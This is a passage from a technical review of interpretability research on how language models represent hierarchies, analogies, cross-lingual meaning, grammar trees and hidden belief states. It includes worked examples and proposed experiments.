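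### Whether the two findings conflict

Tensor products allow meanings to overlap, unlike a theory in which every concept is an isolated unit. They require distinguishable roles, but the items filling those roles can be as similar as we like.

Suppose *piano* is the subject of a sentence, the role "subject" is (1, 0), and the role "object" is (0, 1). Making the piano one unit more beautiful adds

(1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) = [1 0; 0 0]

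This changes only the first column of the matrix, which holds the subject, so whatever fills the object role stays the same. The piano also becomes 0.6 units softer. A model could therefore combine exact roles with graded meanings, and the two studies would describe different parts of the same representation.

They would conflict if one item always had to fill a role completely. DISCOVER treats each pair as fully present or absent, and its edits exchange whole items, so it can't show what happens when a pair is partly present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* hints that degrees matter. In three text-embedding models, sparse autoencoders built directly from the formula explained 92% to 97% of the variation, while ordinary ones explained 98% to 99%. The paper suggests that ordinary autoencoders may do better because they can give each feature a continuous strength.

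Tensor products can also represent a role that is 70% *doctor* and 30% *nurse*, so finding such blends would be evidence against all-or-nothing symbols but not against the formula. Researchers could look for blends by gradually moving an item from *doctor* to *nurse* and recording the probabilities of both words, not just the word the model writes.

The overlap between the axes for *beautiful* and *soft* is symmetric, so it can't show that one contains the other. Roles can represent a one-way relation without any special geometric relation between the items. In one of the syllogisms, "All gamblers are painters" puts *gamblers* in the subject role and *painters* in the predicate role, and exchanging the nouns reverses the containment. But this containment comes from the prompt. DISCOVER treats *dog* and *animal* as two separate items, so its success doesn't show whether a model's vector for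 *dog* already includes the fact that dogs are animals.

A single experiment could test for both roles and graded meanings. Researchers could give a model the sentence "The doctor helped the lawyer", shift its representation of *doctor* towards *kind* in the subject role only, and then ask it about both people. If the model combines roles with graded meanings, its answers about the doctor should also change on related scales, in proportion to each scale's overlap with *kind*, and its answers about the lawyer should change much less.

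## Whether word statistics alone produce the hierarchy

In English Wikipedia, nouns that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other. *Tree*, for example, occurs near *plant* more often than near *organism*. Nava and Wyart measured how quickly this tendency fades with distance in WordNet, and proved that such a decay is enough to arrange word vectors hierarchically. If they are right, the geometry that Park and colleagues found in Gemma may need no explanation beyond how often words occur near each other.

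### How often related words meet

Nava and Wyart removed everything except WordNet nouns from the text and counted how often two nouns came within 16 places of each other, giving closer pairs more weight. Common words often meet by chance, so they compared the probability P(i, j) of finding words i and j together with the product of the words' separate probabilities:

M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

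M is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 when they appear together three times as often as that. It is always between −2 and 2.

They then averaged M over 5,000 sampled pairs for each number of steps d between two words in WordNet. The average fell roughly exponentially, and they fitted it with

f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 d)

The next table applies this curve to a small hierarchy in which organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish.

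| Pair | Steps apart | f(d) | Meetings compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird, animal | 1 | 0.57 | 1.80 times |
| bird, fish | 2 | 0.17 | 1.18 times |
| bird, plant | 3 | 0.05 | 1.05 times |
| bird, flower | 4 | 0.01 | 1.01 times |

The theory assumes that M depends only on this distance. That is roughly true of the averages, even among pairs whose nearest common ancestor is equally deep in the hierarchy. But an average over thousands of pairs is a poor guide to any one of them, and the proofs don't account for the variation around the average.

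### Broad branches before fine ones

Word2vec is an older method that learns one vector per word from which words occur together. Its training approximately makes the dot product of two word vectors equal to M, so M determines how the vectors are arranged. For the four most specific words in the example, the fitted curve gives:

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
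| tree | 0.166 | 1.967 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| bird | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |
| fish | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.166 | 1.967 |

We find the main directions in which these vectors spread out by looking for patterns of values that multiplication by the table only rescales. Suppose we give each plant +1 and each animal −1. Multiplying the entries in the *flower* row by these values and adding the results gives 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 = 2.11. The *tree* row also gives 2.11, and the two animal rows give −2.11. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector of the table, and its eigenvalue of 2.11 measures how far the vectors spread along that direction.

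If we give *bird* +1, *fish* −1 and the plants 0, the row for *bird* gives 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80, and the row for *flower* gives 0.014 − 0.014 = 0. This contrast is also an eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 1.80, and so is the contrast between *flower* and *tree*. The vectors spread further between plants and animals than between birds and fish.

Nava and Wyart prove two theorems that generalise this example to hierarchies in which every concept above the lowest level has two children. If M depends only on distance, every eigenvector can be chosen to be either a depth pattern or a split pattern. A depth pattern gives all words on the same level the same value. A split pattern contrasts the two branches under one concept and is zero for all words outside them.

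The second theorem adds the assumption that f is positive and always decreasing. The largest eigenvalue then belongs to a depth pattern in which every word has the same sign. The strongest split at a higher concept always has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of the strongest split at a lower concept. The main directions therefore separate broad branches first and finer ones later.

We can see why by adding the general words to the example. The plant-animal split now has two parts, a contrast between the words *plant* and *animal* and a contrast between the words below them. M mixes the two parts as follows:

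[1.80 0.74; 0.74 2.11]

The 1.80 in the corner equals the value for *bird* against *fish*, because two words with the same parent are always two steps apart. Adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue, so the higher split, whose eigenvalue here is 2.71, can't be weaker than the lower one. The argument also works for any other fixed number of children, but WordNet is irregular and fits it only approximately.

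### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart built word2vec-style vectors for about 11,700 nouns from the Wikipedia counts and took the whitened unembedding vectors of the same nouns from Gemma 2B. Under each of 21 general concepts, they sampled up to 5,000 hierarchies of 15 words and compared the main directions of the vectors with those predicted from f.

One baseline reassigned vectors at random across the whole vocabulary. A stricter one shuffled only the 15 vectors within each hierarchy, so the topic stayed the same. Both sets of vectors matched the theory clearly better than either baseline. With seven-word hierarchies, 144 concepts qualified, and most of them also beat the stricter baseline.

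The match was much weaker for activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, though still above the baselines. Activations change with the text, so we should expect fixed word counts to explain less of them. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) argue that co-occurrence alone can't account for the geometry inside a transformer, because each layer reshapes it.

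They calculated the average attention from each kind of token to each other kind, and used these averages to predict how a token's average activation changes from layer to layer. Predictions based on co-occurrence were less accurate. But average attention correlates strongly with co-occurrence, which may be why word counts explain as much as they do. Early in the training of three Pythia models, replacing all attention with its averages did not change the prediction error. The replacement began to affect the error around the time the models learned to copy patterns from their context. Co-occurrence may therefore dominate the geometry early in training and matter less later.

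In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) found that two contexts can get similar vectors even when they have no continuation in common. One common version of the co-occurrence account doesn't predict this, because it attributes similar vectors to shared continuations. The small models in the study were trained on inputs such as "768 dark-red small-circle", where the only correct continuation was "red-circle". A red circle and a red square therefore had different continuations, yet contexts that shared a colour or a shape developed similar vectors early in training. In the larger models, this similarity mostly faded with long training. The experiment doesn't rule out counts of word pairs as the source of the similarity, because *dark-red* and *light-red* still come before the same answers.

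### What this does to the right angles

Nava and Wyart also applied Park and colleagues' test of whether a parent's vector is at right angles to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. They used vectors built from the fitted curve. The cosines were close to zero, as in Gemma, but far from zero when the parents were chosen at random.

The seven-word example behaves the same way if we represent each concept by the average vector of its own word and all the words below it. The cosine between *organism* and the difference *animal* − *organism* is −0.02. With *plant* in place of the true parent, it is −0.69. Some of this follows from averaging over nested sets of words. But Nava and Wyart, like Park and colleagues, selected 70% of the words separately for each concept and still found cosines near zero.

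Nava and Wyart built these vectors from WordNet distances and used Wikipedia only to fit how similarity decays with distance, so they supplied the hierarchy themselves. The result shows that this decay is enough to produce near-right angles. Repeating the test with the vectors they had built directly from Wikipedia counts would show whether real, noisy counts are enough too.

Park and colleagues derived the right angles from assumptions about a model's output. The vectors built from the curve involve no model output, yet they have almost the same angles, so the angles are not evidence of a mechanism specific to hierarchy. *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?* (2026) similarly concludes that if a task has several equally good solutions, geometry alone doesn't reveal how a transformer encodes relations.

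Nava and Wyart's results show that word counts could have produced Gemma's geometry. But the geometry's usefulness for prediction could also have produced it, and for most words the two explanations predict the same arrangement. The results therefore don't establish their further conclusion that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it".

Words that often appear near words from a different category would be more informative. Whales are mammals, but people often write about them together with fish and the sea. If word2vec placed *whale* among the fish and Gemma placed it among the mammals, Gemma must have learned something that simple counts don't capture.

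The counts also reflect writers' knowledge of the hierarchy, since people mention birds and fish together partly because both are animals. It is an open question whether a model needs anything more than the counts to recover the hierarchy.

### Whether a symmetric count can give a direction

Nava and Wyart counted each pair in both orders, so M is the same for *dog* and *animal* as for *animal* and *dog*. This loses some evidence about direction, because people write "dogs and other animals" but not "animals and other dogs".

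No method that uses only M can tell which end of a simple chain is the more general. In the chain *poodle*, *dog*, *animal*, neighbours are one step apart and the ends are two steps apart. These distances would be the same if *poodle* were the most general word and *animal* the most specific.

Branching changes this, because a general word has several close neighbours below it while a word at the bottom has only its parent. A symmetric table can then still distinguish between levels, just as a list of mutual friendships can reveal who is popular. In the seven-word example, the two strongest depth patterns are:

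| Eigenvalue | organism | plant, animal | flower, tree, bird, fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 1.73 | −0.72 | −0.05 | 0.35 |

The second pattern rises steadily from general to specific. Its eigenvalue is only slightly below the 1.80 for *bird* against *fish*, so vectors that follow the theory would have a fairly prominent direction for generality.

In a hierarchy where each concept has one parent, depth and distance together determine the whole is-a order. The shallower of two words is an ancestor of the other exactly when the distance between them equals the difference in their depths. *Animal* and *fish* are one level and one step apart, so *animal* is an ancestor of *fish*. *Plant* and *fish* are also one level apart, but they are three steps apart, so *plant* is not an ancestor of *fish*. Symmetric counts could therefore support a one-way relation without any vector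 for "is a", but this would require estimating distances accurately from noisy counts.

The alignment tests don't show whether Gemma has such a direction, because they don't score the depth patterns separately. Models that produce vectors for search provide some evidence. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) reports that a simple, training-free measure on these vectors identified the more general concept in 69.1% of parent-child pairs and 91.3% of pairs where the ancestor was at least two levels up. For concepts on the same level, it gave 50%, as expected.

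A measure of generality can succeed without detecting which concepts belong together. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) raises this problem for models of images and text in which general concepts are supposed to have shorter vectors. If general captions have shorter vectors as a group, the general caption will have the shorter vector both in true pairs and in most random pairings with a specific caption. The paper therefore compares true pairs with reshuffled ones.

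The probes that Diera and Scherp tested by swapping words could likewise have relied on generality and topic. To test whether models learn more about direction than this, researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text with the words shuffled within short windows. Shuffling would roughly preserve co-occurrence counts but destroy phrases like "dogs and other animals". If both models identified the more general of two words equally well, word order would not be needed for that task.

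### Analogies, months and maps

Hierarchy is the third kind of structure for which this line of research has offered an explanation based on co-occurrence. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) starts with attributes that a word either has or lacks, such as being royal or female. It assumes that each attribute independently affects which other words a word appears with. The probability that two words co-occur, divided by the probability expected by chance, is then a product with one factor per attribute. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum, so each attribute can have its own direction.

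With "royal" as the first coordinate and "female" as the second, *king* is (1, −1), *man* is (−1, −1) and *woman* is (−1, 1). Then

king − man + woman = (1, −1) − (−1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1)

which is *queen*. The four words form a parallelogram, because the step from *man* to *king* is the same as the step from *woman* to *queen*.

The analogy still holds even if no sentence contains both members of a pair such as *king* and *queen*. Eight binary attributes give 256 possible words and a co-occurrence table with 65,536 entries. Deleting every pair that differs only in gender removes 256 entries, or 0.4%. Korchinski and colleagues deleted the corresponding pairs from the Wikipedia counts and found that analogies worked almost as well as before.

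Attributes that vary continuously produce curves instead. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found that how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them. For example, with four seasons, suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The contrasts between winter and summer and between spring and autumn both have an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The only other contrast, winter and summer against spring and autumn, has an eigenvalue of 1 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.2. The two strongest contrasts place winter, spring, summer and autumn at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), evenly spaced around a circle.

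The twelve months form such a circle in word vectors and in Gemma 2 2B. Historical years form an open curve, with kinks in the word vectors at the two world wars, and the main directions for US states vary smoothly across the map. The months still formed a circle after the researchers deleted all co-occurrences between months. *Ski* still appears more often with *December* than with *August*, and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order.

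Researchers could run a similar deletion test for hierarchies by removing every co-occurrence of a word with its ancestors, such as *dog* with *animal*, and checking whether the broad and fine branches remain. If the branches remained, the geometry could not depend on sentences like "a dog is an animal".

The circle of months has the same problem with direction as the chain from *poodle* to *animal*. The interval from March to April is as long as the interval from April to March, so the counts determine which months are neighbours but not which of two neighbours comes first. A language model that correctly continues "The month after March is" must have learned the order from something else. Karkada and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't explain how a model uses context. For example, *May* is ambiguous, and in Gemma the arrangement of the months becomes more nearly circular from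 layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that *May* is a month.

### One language or what languages share

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found evidence that language models share representations across languages. They compared activations for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations in four models. In the middle layers, a sentence was closer to its translation than to unrelated sentences. If geometry comes from word counts, a model trained on several languages might instead have a separate hierarchy for each.

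This shared space often resembles English. When Wu and colleagues decoded Llama 3's middle activations for Chinese text as if they came from the last layer, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word from about layer 17 until just before the end. In Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese even for English text. BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced, had no clearly dominant language, although it also placed translations close together. The resemblance to English therefore seems to come from the mix of training data, and a shared space doesn't require one dominant language.

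The models also use this space. Adding the difference between the activations for the English words *good* and *bad* to Llama 3's activations made its Spanish and Chinese text more positive, about as effectively as when the difference came from the equivalent Spanish or Chinese words.

Joint training could still cause the sharing, because one network has to handle all the languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) removed this possibility by comparing small models, each trained on a single language from separate text. The study measured how similarly two models arranged a set of translated sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average across 36 pairs of languages was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were mismatched.

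After a single rotation per pair of models, the vector nearest to a sentence's in the other model belonged to the right translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. The co-occurrence theory predicts something like this. If two languages had the same table M, their word vectors would have the same dot products, and two sets of vectors with the same dot products can differ only by a rotation or reflection. People who speak different languages write about much the same world, so the tables should be similar. The experiment used activations for whole sentences, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

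The researchers also tested the rotated activations inside the other model, replacing the activation for a country in a German prompt with the rotated English activation for a different country. This made the second country's capital more probable in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for random activations and 98% for activations from the German model itself. Across five target languages, the rates ranged from 66% to 85%. A higher probability doesn't always change the model's answer, but the rotation carries over facts as well as general topic.

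The match is incomplete, and it is closer between similar languages. English and German scored 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic scored 0.64, and differences in syntax predicted these scores better than anything else tested. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that multilingual models also share more grammatical mechanisms between similar languages, and that the amount of training text in each language has hardly any effect. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) cites earlier evidence that grammar is more widely shared than the processing of word meanings, which would weaken the case for a universal is-a hierarchy.

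*Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) offers a useful way to separate the two, based on a model that translates between 200 languages:

activation ≈ concept + language + remainder for this concept in this language

If the remainder were zero, the step from *fish* to *bird* would be the same in every language, because the language part would cancel. Anything specific to one language's hierarchy has to be in the remainder.

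None of these studies tested is-a relations, and most hierarchies are too similar across languages to show where the structure comes from. Colours are a possible exception, because Russian has separate basic words for dark blue and light blue, *siniy* and *goluboy*, and no everyday word for both, whereas English puts *navy* and *azure* under *blue*. Researchers could train one model only on Russian and another only on English, then measure how close the two blues are in each model relative to green. If the hierarchy comes mainly from what people everywhere write about, the two blues should be about equally close in both models. If it depends on which general words a language has, they should be further apart in the Russian model.

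## Models trained on artificial languages with a known structure

Nobody has a complete set of rules for English or Russian, but researchers who write the rules of an artificial language know the correct structure of every sentence. They can also calculate the best possible prediction for each token.

A simple artificial language might have two tokens, a and b, with every sentence made up of a phrase P followed by a phrase Q. P is either "ab" or "aba", Q is either "bb" or "aab", and all choices are equally likely. The sentences "ababb" and "abaab" both begin with "aba", but the third token belongs to P in the first and to Q in the second, so a reader who has seen only "aba" can't tell which phrase that token is in. The training text contains no labels for P and Q, so a model whose activations distinguish them must have inferred the distinction.

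### Phrases within phrases

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote much harder grammars of this kind. Their hardest has a root symbol at the top, three tokens at the bottom, and five levels in between, each with three kinds of phrase. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down. A typical sentence has about 250 tokens, and there are probably more than 10⁸⁰ possible sentences, so a model can't succeed by memorising them.

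They trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small on 4.9 billion tokens, then trained linear probes to predict which kind of phrase contains each token at each level. A probe could combine activations from the whole sentence, because later tokens may determine which phrase an earlier one is in. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent for the hardest grammar, where guessing would give about 33%.

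| Network | Smallest phrases | Second level | Third level | Fourth level | Largest phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 design | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2 with relative positions | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| GPT-2 with fixed attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

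The network with relative positions uses a rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Probes could recover a good deal from tokens and positions alone, judging by the untrained network's scores, but training that network raised its scores by 26 to 51 percentage points. Other probes located the ends of phrases almost perfectly. The ends and kinds of all the phrases together determine the whole tree.

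For the last token of a phrase, the probes needed only the activations at or next to that token, so the model seems to gather information about a phrase where the phrase ends. DeBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, did worse on the largest phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it can usually fill a gap from the nearest 20 or so tokens, which makes the top of the tree less useful. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* reports that other fill-in models can approximate exact inference on tree-structured sequences, so DeBERTa's weakness may depend on the grammar.

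### Attention between the ends of phrases

The standard way to parse such a sentence is dynamic programming, which analyses short stretches first and then combines them. In "abaab", tokens 1 to 2 form a P and tokens 3 to 5 form a Q, so tokens 1 to 5 form a sentence. If a model keeps its information about P at token 2 and about Q at token 5, it has to move the information about P to token 5, which attention can do.

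Attention also depends strongly on distance, so Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention for each distance. The remaining attention ran mainly from the end of one phrase to the end of another and was strongest between neighbouring phrases, which is the pattern that dynamic programming requires. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) supports the interpretation by constructing a transformer that parses in this way, although this shows only that a transformer can do so.

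The network with fixed attention complicates this account. Each of its attention heads averages a set number of recent tokens regardless of what they are, so it can't attend selectively to the ends of phrases. Probes nevertheless recovered its phrases about as well as those of any other version. Its predictions were further from the correct probabilities than those of the network with relative positions, but closer than those of the standard design. In the journal version of the paper, Allen-Zhu and Li call uniform attention "surprisingly effective". Attention between phrase ends therefore probably improves prediction, but probes can recover the tree without it. Allen-Zhu and Li also didn't edit the encoded phrases to see whether the predictions changed, so their evidence for dynamic programming is correlational.

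### The order in which a model learns the tree

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, tracked how the tree formed during training. The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols per level, and the model predicts only the last token of a sentence. Parley tested the model on sentences whose phrases all have three parts.

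If the model knows that the last phrase has three parts, the first two leave about two candidates for the third, which gives a prediction loss of ln 2, or 0.69. But the last three tokens could also be a stray token followed by a two-part phrase. For a model that can't distinguish these cases, Parley's formula gives

loss ≈ ln 2 + (1 − ¼) ln 2 = 1.21

The training loss levelled off near 1.21, then near 0.69, and then fell in further steps. At each step, probes became able to read another hidden phrase. The first was the three-token phrase just before the last one, then its neighbour to the left, and finally the nine-token phrase at the start of the sentence. In networks with 6 and 12 layers, probes could read that largest phrase by the middle of the network, and the later layers refined the prediction. *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies* also describes a layer-by-layer progression in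 the information that classical parsers use.

The test is hard because the grammar allows 1,872 tree shapes, and only about one training sentence in 8,000 has the shape tested. The model must have learned rules that apply even to a shape this rare. Like Allen-Zhu and Li, though, Parley used probes and did not intervene on the hidden phrases.

A model can discover such phrases without labels from the contexts in which they appear. In the small language above, "ab" and "aba" can both come before "bb" or "aab", and these shared contexts identify them as two forms of the same phrase. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* shows that networks can learn to parse by grouping sequences in this way. Word statistics and a hidden tree can therefore be compatible explanations for a model's structure, since here the tree produces the statistics and the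 model recovers the tree from them.

### Keeping track of a hidden state

Many processes that generate text have no tree structure. Suppose a process has two hidden states and stays in its current state with probability 0.9 after each token. It emits "0" with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.3 in the second, and otherwise emits "1". A reader sees only the tokens, but can use them to keep a running probability for each state. Together, these probabilities are called a belief state.

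From an even start, seeing "0" raises the probability of the first state to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727

The process may then switch, so the probability for the next step is

0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682

Repeating these two steps gives a belief for every text:

| Text so far | Belief in the first state | Probability that "0" comes next |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.500 | 0.550 |
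| 0 | 0.682 | 0.641 |
| 1 | 0.278 | 0.439 |
| 00 | 0.781 | 0.690 |
| 01 | 0.404 | 0.502 |
| 10 | 0.505 | 0.553 |
| 11 | 0.179 | 0.390 |

"01" and "10" contain the same tokens but lead to different beliefs, because recent evidence counts for more. For any number of hidden states, we can write the belief as a row of probabilities η. If T is the table of probabilities for emitting the observed token and moving from each state to each other state, the update is

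new η = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

In this example, the probability of "0" is always 0.3 plus half the belief, so each determines the other. Finding the belief in a model's activations would therefore show little more than finding its next prediction. A better test would use a process in which different beliefs lead to the same next prediction.

### A fractal in the activations

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a process that has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Repeated updates map the triangle into itself, and the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales.

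They trained a four-layer transformer on text from this process, then fitted a linear map from its final activations, which have 64 numbers each, to the correct beliefs. The map's outputs formed the fractal. Their mean squared error was about 0.0004, which means a typical error of about 0.02 in probability.

A flexible enough map might produce the pattern by itself, so they ran several controls. Fitting the map on 20% of the data and testing it on the rest gave a similar error. When they shuffled the beliefs among the texts, which keeps the fractal but breaks its link to the activations, the map sent every text to the centre of the triangle. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved along with the model's predictions.

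A second process separates beliefs from next-token predictions. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1, and then repeats. An observer who knows the position in this cycle makes the same prediction before the first bit and before the second, since 0 and 1 are equally likely at both. The observer still has to tell these positions apart to predict later bits. The process has 36 belief states. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the model's representations of them, while distances between the next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. The model therefore represented distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next token.

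A linear map could recover these beliefs from all the layers together, but not from any single layer. Combining the layers gives the map at least 256 numbers, and there are at most 2,046 different texts of up to ten bits, so a held-out test would be especially important here. But the published held-out and shuffled tests cover only the three-state process. Someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the second task without a linear representation, so such a representation isn't inevitable. Shai and colleagues did not test whether their models use the beliefs to make predictions.

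### Several processes at once

Natural text has many things to keep track of at once, such as topic, grammar and speaker. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes by turning each combination of their outputs into a single token. Nothing in the 432 resulting tokens showed that there were five parts.

A model could represent every combination of the five processes' hidden states jointly or keep a separate belief for each process. With three dimensions for the state of each process, the joint option requires 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. Separate beliefs require two per process, or ten in total, because the probabilities in each belief must add up to 1. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variation in the activations, and the processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. The same separation appeared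 when the processes formed a chain in which each one depended on those above it.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. A reader who doesn't know whether a token is genuine can't update the five beliefs independently, because the token is evidence about either all of them or none. Keeping the beliefs separate therefore loses information. The models' representations still used about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps, and with enough noise they expanded later. This suggests that transformers tend to represent parts separately even when the data doesn't quite justify it.

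This is good evidence for distinct units in the sense of separable subspaces. But the beliefs vary continuously within each subspace, and texts that lead to similar predictions are represented close together.

### Larger models and more natural text

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave ordinary pretrained models long sequences from processes with hidden states, without training the models further. In Qwen3 1.7B, a linear probe with enough dimensions could read the correct beliefs about the hidden state almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. They then replaced the model's activations with those from another sequence. When the hidden state changed slowly and the tokens were noisy, replacing activations in the first few layers had no effect, although a probe could already read the beliefs there. Replacing them in later layers shifted the prediction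 as expected. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe could also read the beliefs, but none of the replacements had the expected effect.

They also compared several methods the models might be using. Of these, a weighted sum of the last few tokens had the strongest overall effect on predictions. They conclude that the models approximate the correct beliefs from a limited window of text rather than updating them exactly with each token.

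In the two-state process, a short window of recent symbols gives nearly the same beliefs as the whole sequence. Suppose one reader starts out certain of the first state and another certain of the second. After both have read "01010101", their beliefs are 0.35 and 0.26, so the starting point hardly matters. Finding the geometry of beliefs in a model therefore doesn't show how the model computed it.

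*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) hid a process in readable English. Gemma 2 2B wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens, then changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on only this text.

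A probe on this model explained 49% of the variation in the correct beliefs and identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for a perfect observer. For a control model trained on text that jumped between the eight directions at random, the figures were 41% and 52%. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the directions, and only a small part from learning which direction tends to follow which.

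The eight states also formed a faint ring inside the model. Jerpelea measured the ring only on text before the first change of direction, because traces of a neighbouring state could otherwise have produced one. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle, the true one fitted best and explained 38% of the variation between the states. The effect is modest, because the average over all orders is necessarily 2/7, or 29%. The process was equally likely to move either way around the ring, so the experiment could not show whether the model encodes direction. A process that moved only clockwise would test whether the model encodes which state comes next.

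In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief triangles and similar shapes in Gemma 2 9B, where no structure had been planted. Levinson grouped related sparse autoencoder features and found 13 candidates. A position inside such a shape should predict the next token better than the best single feature does. Five candidates passed this test on at least some texts, and none of three random groups did. Steering the model also seemed to work for only one of the five, and its score of 0.42 was not far above the 0.36 of the best random group. That candidate's corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person language, although the second-person corner was unreliable. The evidence is preliminary, and the candidates concern grammar and style, not categories such as *animal*.

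### From predicting text to representing meaning

Even when the underlying tree is discrete, a reader's knowledge of it is continuous. In the language of a's and b's, a reader who has seen "aba" should give a probability of 2/3 that the third token belongs to P. If the next token is b, the probability rises to 1, and if it is a, the probability falls to 1/2. A probe that reports only the most likely phrase hides this uncertainty, so high accuracy on phrase labels doesn't show that a model represents phrases as discrete symbols.

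In both lines of work, the activations reflect what a model needs to predict its training text, including its errors. When Allen-Zhu and Li added grammatical errors to the training data, their models learned to continue correct beginnings correctly and faulty ones with more errors. How carefully a text is written is another hidden state that helps with prediction.

A parse tree, however, shows which words are parts of a phrase, as *dog* is part of "the old dog", rather than which concepts are kinds of others, as a dog is a kind of animal. The closest test of the second relation in these studies is a grammar in which Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each of the three bottom symbols with a set of words, much as "noun" stands for many nouns. The model's input vectors for words from the same set formed groups. But the grammar had only one level of word categories, so the test can't show how a model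 would place *dog* under *animal*. Researchers could test this using an artificial language with nested word categories, because they would know the exact hierarchy.

Natural language also differs in scale. Allen-Zhu and Li note that models with about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar derived from a collection of parsed English sentences. Much of the difficulty of English must therefore lie outside its phrase structure, including in the meanings of words. An exact belief state for everything that affects a text would need far more dimensions than a language model has, so the model would have to compress it. The theory doesn't yet determine which distinctions the model would keep.

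The theory also doesn't explain how a model extends what it knows to new cases. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that an account of ideal prediction doesn't determine what a model will do with sequences it has never seen. Much of the value of knowing that dogs are animals comes from applying it to new cases. For example, a reader who comes across an unfamiliar breed of dog can infer that it breathes and eats.
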